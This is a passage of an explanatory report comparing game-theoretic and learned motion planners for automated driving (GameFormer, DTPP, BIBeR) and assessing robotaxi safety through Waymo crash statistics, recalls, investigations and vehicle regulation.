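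In *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2024) moved all the game solving offline. They solved many two-car games from random starting positions and trained a network to predict the outcome, such as which car would be ahead in a race. On the road, an ordinary planner optimises a short trajectory and adds the network's prediction for the final state. The network replaces the grid-based look-up table that Fisac and colleagues used for the same purpose.

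With this method, the planner no longer solves a game in each planning cycle, but it again treats the other car's short-term path as a fixed forecast. In the tests, an oracle supplied that forecast from the other car's own plan, with noise added in the races. Kim and colleagues limit the method to two vehicles and to the road layouts used in training.

A network can output the whole solution to a game. In *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (2022), players learned a competitive game through about 1,500 turns of self-play, and the trained solver then took an average of 2 milliseconds to compute a solution. A trajectory optimiser inside the solver still enforces limits on the players' states and controls. But the solver works in a single pass and doesn't check whether any player could do better, so the quality of the equilibrium depends on how well training covered the situation.

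*Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (2022) describes a network that turns any payoff table directly into an equilibrium. When a table has several equilibria, the engineer has to choose which one the network should learn. In the merge table, a network that averaged the two non-random equilibria would have each driver go half the time. Both would go in a quarter of merges, and each driver's average cost would be 27, far worse than in either equilibrium.

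### Levels of response inside a network

*GameFormer* (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023) builds level-k reasoning into the network. The first decoder predicts several possible trajectories for each driver separately. Each later decoder receives everyone else's predicted trajectories from the previous level and predicts a response. Running four levels therefore takes a fixed amount of computation, unlike a best-response loop.

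Training rewards each level for matching recorded driving and penalises it for coming close to the other drivers' trajectories from the previous level. The penalty is proportional to 1/(d + 1), where d is the distance in metres. In 400 recorded scenes, the share of ego plans that hit another car's recorded path fell from 3.8% with no response levels to 2.0% with four, then rose to 2.4% with six. Huang, Liu and Lv suggest that people reason to only a limited depth. But six levels worked best in their separate prediction test, so the best number probably depends on the task and the network.

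GameFormer's response levels don't guarantee an equilibrium, because a decoder trained mostly to imitate people isn't minimising any driver's cost, and the collision penalty applies only during training. In closed-loop tests with replayed traffic, GameFormer avoided collisions and stayed on its route in 73% of scenes. A separate optimiser that corrected its trajectory raised this to 94.5%. An earlier planner without response levels reached 92.2% with the same optimiser, so the optimiser improved results far more than the levels did. The optimiser treats the predicted traffic as fixed, so the last step is predict-then-plan.

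Huang, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *DTPP*, use a network to predict a different response to each plan. DTPP's planner works as follows:

1. Generate up to 30 ego trajectories for the next three seconds.
2. Predict how the surrounding cars would respond to each one.
3. Score the results with a learned cost function and keep the best five.
4. Extend each of these by six options, up to eight seconds ahead, and predict and score again.
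5. Choose the first stage that leads to the best overall result.

The network processes the scene once and then predicts the responses to all the plans together. This took 98 milliseconds per planning cycle, compared with 599 for a predictor that handles one plan at a time. Without discarding the weaker plans in step 3, it took 200 milliseconds. Discarding these plans works only because the cost function is learned. With an unlearned cost function, it reduced the score in IDM traffic from 77 to 32.

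Letting the predictions depend on the ego vehicle's plan raised DTPP's score from 84 to 90, although the predictions were slightly less accurate. But only the other vehicles respond to the plan, as in a Stackelberg game with the ego vehicle as leader. DTPP also loses some interpretability, since five of the ten terms in its cost function are unnamed learned features.

### How BIBeR combines prediction with a game

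BIBeR, short for Bayesian Iterative Best Response, keeps more of the game visible. The network only predicts what each neighbouring driver might do, and an explicit calculation works out how those choices fit together. As Distelzweig and colleagues described it in December 2025, each planning cycle has five steps:

1. A rule-based generator called SPDM proposes 128 trajectories for the ego vehicle over the next four seconds, including lane changes.
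2. A network called LAformer predicts five trajectories for each neighbour, with a probability for each. It considers each neighbour separately.
3. The planner checks every pair of trajectories from different vehicles for collisions and near misses.
4. It goes through the vehicles in turn, starting with the ego vehicle, and raises or lowers the weight of each trajectory according to how well it fits the others' current weights. It repeats this ten times.
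5. It follows the ego trajectory with the highest final probability.

The trajectories stay fixed during the game, so the planner can reuse the collision checks from step 3 in every round and avoid the repeated trajectory optimisation of ordinary iterative best response. But reweighting the five predictions cannot produce a human behaviour that isn't among them.

In each round, a trajectory's weight w changes according to

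new w = w × exp(c × R),

where R is its reward and c is the planner's confidence that this driver is responding as the game predicts. Suppose LAformer gives the human on the main carriageway a 90% chance of holding speed and a 10% chance of easing off. The ego vehicle's most likely plan is to merge, so holding speed scores 1 point worse in every round. With c = 1, the odds of holding speed fall by a factor of e, about 2.7, each round. After three rounds the probability is 31%, and after ten it is 0.04%. With c = 0.1, it is still 77% after ten rounds, and with c = 0 it stays at 90%, which is plain predict-then-plan.

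The planner sets c by comparing each driver's observed motion with two forecasts, one from the game and one from LAformer alone. If c is 0.5 and the observed motion is four times as likely under LAformer's forecast, Bayes' rule gives

c = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.2.

If a human keeps failing to make room, the planner therefore moves back towards the original prediction. This can take a while because consecutive observations may barely distinguish the two predictions. In a tenth of a second, a driver who brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels only half a centimetre less than one who doesn't brake.

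The confidence value matters because the rest of the design favours predictions in which other drivers yield. The reward includes progress and comfort only for the ego vehicle, so a modelled neighbour loses nothing by slowing down, as if the cost of yielding in the merge table were zero. The ego vehicle also updates first, so the others adapt to it. When Distelzweig and colleagues made it update last, BIBeR behaved more like a predict-then-plan system and its performance fell sharply. In tests with learned traffic, adding the confidence value improved the time-to-collision score, most clearly in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other scores.

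BIBeR's score on the full interPlan benchmark fell from 56 to 49 when it used a more sophisticated network that predicts all the drivers' motion together. Such a network's predictions already determine who will yield, which leaves less for the game solver to compute.

A planner can solve a similar game without a neural network. In *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023), the ego vehicle chooses a gap and decides whether to stay in its lane, change lanes or edge over to test the other driver. The surrounding traffic can only assert itself or yield. The planner simulates every combination, adjusts the costs for its beliefs about the other drivers, and finds an exact equilibrium in the table of costs. If there are several equilibria, it picks the one with the lowest total cost. If there are none,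 the ego vehicle acts as a Stackelberg follower. An engineer can check every cell of the table, but the two hand-written responses cover much less of human behaviour than LAformer's five predictions per car.

### What the game adds to BIBeR's scores

Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR on the routine Val14 scenes and interPlan's 30 lane-change scenes. The traffic followed either the IDM or SMART, the model trained on recordings. SPDM on its own is the most useful comparison, because it uses the same proposal generator as BIBeR but picks a trajectory by assuming that other cars hold their velocity. A version called BIBeR-CV first uses this assumption to reduce the proposals to 28.

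| | Val14, IDM | Lane changes, IDM | Val14, SMART | Lane changes, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF (imitation)** | 77.0 | 55.2 | 71.8 | 37.7 |
| **Diffusion Planner (imitation)** | 82.8 | 26.0 | 77.8 | 29.8 |
| **PDM (rules)** | 92.1 | 61.6 | 89.1 | 54.1 |
| **GameFormer** | 79.8 | 30.5 | 78.1 | 38.0 |
| **DTPP** | 66.1 | 67.9 | 62.4 | 45.9 |
| **SPDM (rules, no game)** | 92.72 | 84.07 | 88.53 | 63.40 |
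| **BIBeR** | 89.79 | 81.17 | 87.36 | 70.03 |
| **BIBeR-CV** | 92.75 | 84.53 | 89.57 | 66.04 |

BIBeR's lead over PDM in lane changes comes mostly from SPDM, which, unlike PDM, can change lanes. With IDM traffic, SPDM scores 84.07 without solving a game. BIBeR-CV raises this by less than half a point, and BIBeR without the filter lowers it by almost three. SPDM already includes a simple assumption about interaction. When it proposes a lane change, it accounts for the car ahead in the next lane but not the cars behind, on the grounds that the ego vehicle can influence them. This works well with IDM traffic because IDM cars always brake for a vehicle that has entered their lane.

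SMART cars are less predictable, and with them the game adds 6.6 points in lane changes. Each of the 30 scenes is worth up to 3.3 points, so the gain amounts to about two scenes. BIBeR avoided at-fault collisions in 29 scenes, compared with 28 for SPDM, and kept a safe time to collision in 26, compared with 20. But it met the comfort limits in only 22, compared with 28, and made slightly less progress along the route. This suggests that the game mainly helped BIBeR choose safer gaps rather than merge more boldly. LAformer and SMART both learned from recordings in the same dataset, which may make SMART cars easier for BIBeR to predict than real drivers would be.

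BIBeR scored about a point lower than SPDM on the routine scenes with SMART traffic. Solving a game can introduce errors without any benefit when nobody needs to negotiate.

DTPP's results show how much scores depend on the test. It scored 90 in its own paper, on 200 scenes that excluded several mostly static scene types, but 66 on Val14 with the same kind of traffic. PDM scored about 92 on both, so Val14's scenes can't simply have been harder for every planner.

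### BIBeR's running time

The number of rounds has little effect on BIBeR's score after the first. These results are from another set of randomly chosen scenes with IDM traffic:

| Rounds | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 61.9 | 172 ms |
| **1** | 89.9 | 183 ms |
| **2** | 90.4 | 189 ms |
| **3** | 90.5 | 198 ms |
| **10** | 90.9 | 257 ms |

Only part of the increase from 61.9 to 89.9 can be credited to the game, because before the first round all the ego proposals have equal weight and the planner happens to pick a very slow one. SPDM, which ranks the same kind of proposals with its own cost function, scores 92.5 on these scenes.

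Each round of BIBeR takes only about 8.5 milliseconds, but the work before the first round takes 172 milliseconds, which already exceeds a 100-millisecond cycle. The true delay is longer, because Distelzweig and colleagues leave the prediction network and the proposal generator out of their runtime analysis. Most of the 172 milliseconds is probably spent comparing trajectories. With ten neighbours there are 7,525 pairs of trajectories, and checking each pair at 40 moments takes about 300,000 comparisons. The comparisons are independent, so a graphics processor could do many at once, and Distelzweig and colleagues expect a version in C or C++ to run in real time. Running two rounds instead of ten would save another 68 milliseconds and barely lower the score.

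*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* combines PDM with a self-play policy, a simpler hybrid that already fits into the planning cycle. It took well under 100 milliseconds per step, even when it simulated the policy's candidate actions four seconds ahead. The hybrid doesn't solve a game while driving, so any ability to anticipate how others will respond has to come from the policy's training. The policy's reward can stay simple because a scoring function handles comfort and lane position during planning.

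All of BIBeR's results came from simulated traffic. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora tested their differentiable game on a small wheeled robot that had to follow a person without knowing where the person was going. Planning took an average of 35 milliseconds on a mobile processor. But the robot's top speed was 0.8 metres a second and it had only one person to respond to, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would handle a merge at 20 metres a second.

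## Judging planners already on public roads

Robotaxis interact with human drivers every day, but outsiders can't see their code, their logs or the trajectories their planners rejected. The public evidence comes from the companies' own descriptions, crash reports and official investigations.

### Waymo's account of its system

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, drives more autonomous miles than any other company in the US. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a move from many small modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights, to fewer, larger learned models. Waymo trains smaller versions of these models to run on the car's computer. The car combines cameras, lidar and radar with a detailed map.

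A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it needs verifying as much as the planner does. To judge it, an outsider would need to know how hard it assumes other drivers might brake and how often it overrides the planner.

Waymo also relies on closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic. Another model, the Waymo Critic, searches for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. This is a sensible way to find rare failures, but the simulation results depend on how the simulated drivers react, as the nuPlan tests showed.

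### The case for a single network

Tesla and the British company Wayve favour a more fully end-to-end system, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. In an October 2025 post, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued that engineers can't write down everything a driver weighs up, such as whether to avoid a large puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. He also argued that a fixed interface between perception and planning loses information, and that a single network takes a predictable time to run. Wayve's researchers had made a similar case for learning to drive from data in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021).

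On the ramp, if the perception software passes on only the position and speed of the human's car, the planner has no information about whether the driver has turned to look at the ego vehicle. But Waymo's larger models can also learn which details matter. Waymo objects that the failures of a pure end-to-end system are hard to understand. Elluswamy replied that Tesla's network can still produce readable outputs, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene. An engineer would still have to test whether those outputs influence the trajectory.

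Crash records cannot settle this disagreement. IIHS notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

### Crashes per mile

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of impact. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the current rule covers crashes with specified property damage, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, a hospitalisation, a death, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

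Waymo combines these reports with its mileage on a public data page. The most recent independent comparison is by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Both compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities, leave out freeways, and count crashes regardless of fault. Rates are per million miles:

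| Source and driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo, 271.3 million to June 2026** | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| | Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| **Teoh and colleagues, 50 million, 2021–2024** | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
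| | Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows follow from the crash counts if we treat the human rate as exact. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes, but it had three. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%.

Waymo's methods have been peer reviewed, but its own researchers wrote the most recent paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Teoh and two colleagues are independent of Waymo, though they too rely on its mileage and crash reports. Operators had to report even trivial contacts during the study period, so they read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 of 736 crashes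 across all operators, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

The choice of human benchmark greatly affects how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars still do better in both comparisons, with injury-crash rates 90% lower in one and 76% lower in the other.

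The correction for unreported crashes assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without it, the human rate in the first row would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%.

Many robotaxis are also empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to injure. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more serious crashes of several driverless fleets with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had people in it. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. They can't explain Waymo's overall advantage, however, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

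### Who hits whom

The types of crashes give some evidence about how the cars interact with other drivers. Waymo's data page lists 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% below the 404 expected from the human benchmark. It lists 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% below the expected 169.

In most rear-end crashes involving a robotaxi, the other driver hits the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, although this estimate is based on only two crashes. The cars were hit from behind 40% less often, but the 95% interval ranges from 65% less to 3% more.

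Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were hit. For human-driven vehicles the ratio is 1, since every such crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. The low ratio could mean that automated vehicles are good at keeping their distance, but it could also partly mean that they brake in ways following drivers don't expect and so get hit more often. Jang found no sign that unusual stopping was distorting the ratio, because the driverless vehicles were stationary at impact in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. But a vehicle can brake abruptly and still be moving when the car behind hits it.

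Crash counts also leave out most of the frozen robot problem. A robotaxi that waits too long at a junction and delays the drivers behind it appears in the crash data only if somebody hits it.

### The miles needed for a claim about deaths

Deaths are too rare for most crash records to say much about them. Suppose a fleet has a constant fatality rate of λ per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is

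P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

The 95% upper limit is the rate λ at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n.

According to NHTSA (2026), the US had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would need

3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) = 273 million miles without a death.

Waymo would need 2.7 billion miles to show that its rate is below a tenth of the national one. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* put Waymo's total at 96 million miles in June 2025, so the fleet drove about 175 million miles over the following year. At that pace, 2.7 billion miles would take more than 15 years.

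One death in n miles raises the upper limit to about 4.74/n, so the required distance rises from 273 million miles to 431 million. The death need not be the planner's fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. A comparison that counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash would include that Waymo.

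The national rate is also only a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles involved. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues had about 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have a 33% chance of the same result. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

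### Why crash rates do not isolate the planner

A crash rate measures the whole service, not just the planner. Waymo's planner benefits from three kinds of sensor, a detailed map and the validation layer, and in unusual situations the car can request information from a remote employee. A mediocre planner with this help might have a lower crash rate than a good planner without it.

Some crashes have almost nothing to do with planning. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and found that human error caused most of them. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin, when a front wheel came off. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* covers a July 2026 filing about a car in Miami Beach that made a U-turn into a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a Waymo that had already stopped.

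A planner's record also depends on which roads it drives. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a June recall after Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. By November, the company had recalled 4,488 vehicles after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final fix. The precaution is reasonable, but it means the cars' recent record includes few of the high-speed merges that are hardest for a planner.

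Waymo's figures also combine many software releases. At 175 million miles a year, a release that ran for one month would cover about 15 million miles and have around 10 injury crashes. A count of 10 is compatible with an average from 5 to 18, so one month's crashes would reveal only a very large change in safety.

For the same reasons, we cannot tell from the record whether game-theoretic or learned planners are better. The federal crash files list the operator but not the planning method. A fair test would run both kinds of planner in the same cars, on the same streets, with the same safety filter. Suppose one planner had Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other had 20% fewer. The fleet would need to drive about 530 million miles with each planner to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

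### School buses and a right turn

Official investigations can reveal problems that crash rates don't show. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's robotaxis drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the new software.

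Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents do not affect the crash rates. A planner that passes buses illegally can still be dangerous even if it has never hit anyone, because the rule exists to protect a child who steps out. Teoh and colleagues note that the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a separate crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

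The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* contains a July 2026 filing about a more ordinary interaction. A Waymo in Las Vegas was signalling right and slowing for a stop sign when an SUV approached from behind, moved to the right and clipped the Waymo's rear corner. The SUV then hit a utility pole, and its driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo described both vehicles' movements, but not how hard the Waymo braked or whether its planner had predicted that the SUV would pass on the right. An investigator would need those details to decide whether a different trajectory could have prevented the crash.

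Operators write these descriptions themselves, which can affect how readers assign roles. Jang used a language model to code the descriptions and compared the results with a separate record of where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, the contact record showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle. The language model coded it that way in only seven of them, even though it was instructed to judge by contact alone.

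### Regulation

The US lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, after telling NHTSA that they met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day to examine the technical data behind the certification, including Tesla's decisions that some standards did not apply. Those standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, so compliance provides little information about how a vehicle's planner merges.

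For driving behaviour, the US system relies mainly on crash reports, recalls and investigations after deployment. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition, supported by three video links, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The agency is still deciding whether to grant it. Teoh and colleagues recommend also requiring operators to report their mileage by month and location, and to say whether a remote employee was controlling the vehicle or only advising it.

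The United Nations rules, which many countries outside the US apply, require approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available to take over. It requires the system not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the original text gives a specific test for a slower car that cuts in. If the cutting-in car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

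v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second for a short delay. If the automated car is travelling at 20 metres a second and the other car cuts in at 14, the threshold is 0.85 seconds, or a gap of about 5 metres. This is a precise requirement, but it covers only the automated car's response, not whether it can negotiate a merge of its own.

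The regulation also requires a recorder that logs when the system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The recorder does not have to store the trajectories the planner rejected or its predictions about other drivers. UN working groups have since written a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It requires audits, monitoring once the vehicles are in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

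Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than the human benchmark in the crash comparisons, which, as Teoh and colleagues point out, includes drivers who were impaired, distracted or aggressive. A crash rate 68% below the average therefore doesn't show that a vehicle meets the British standard. To find out, a regulator would need to know how often careful and competent drivers crash, but the mileage data don't separate them from other drivers.
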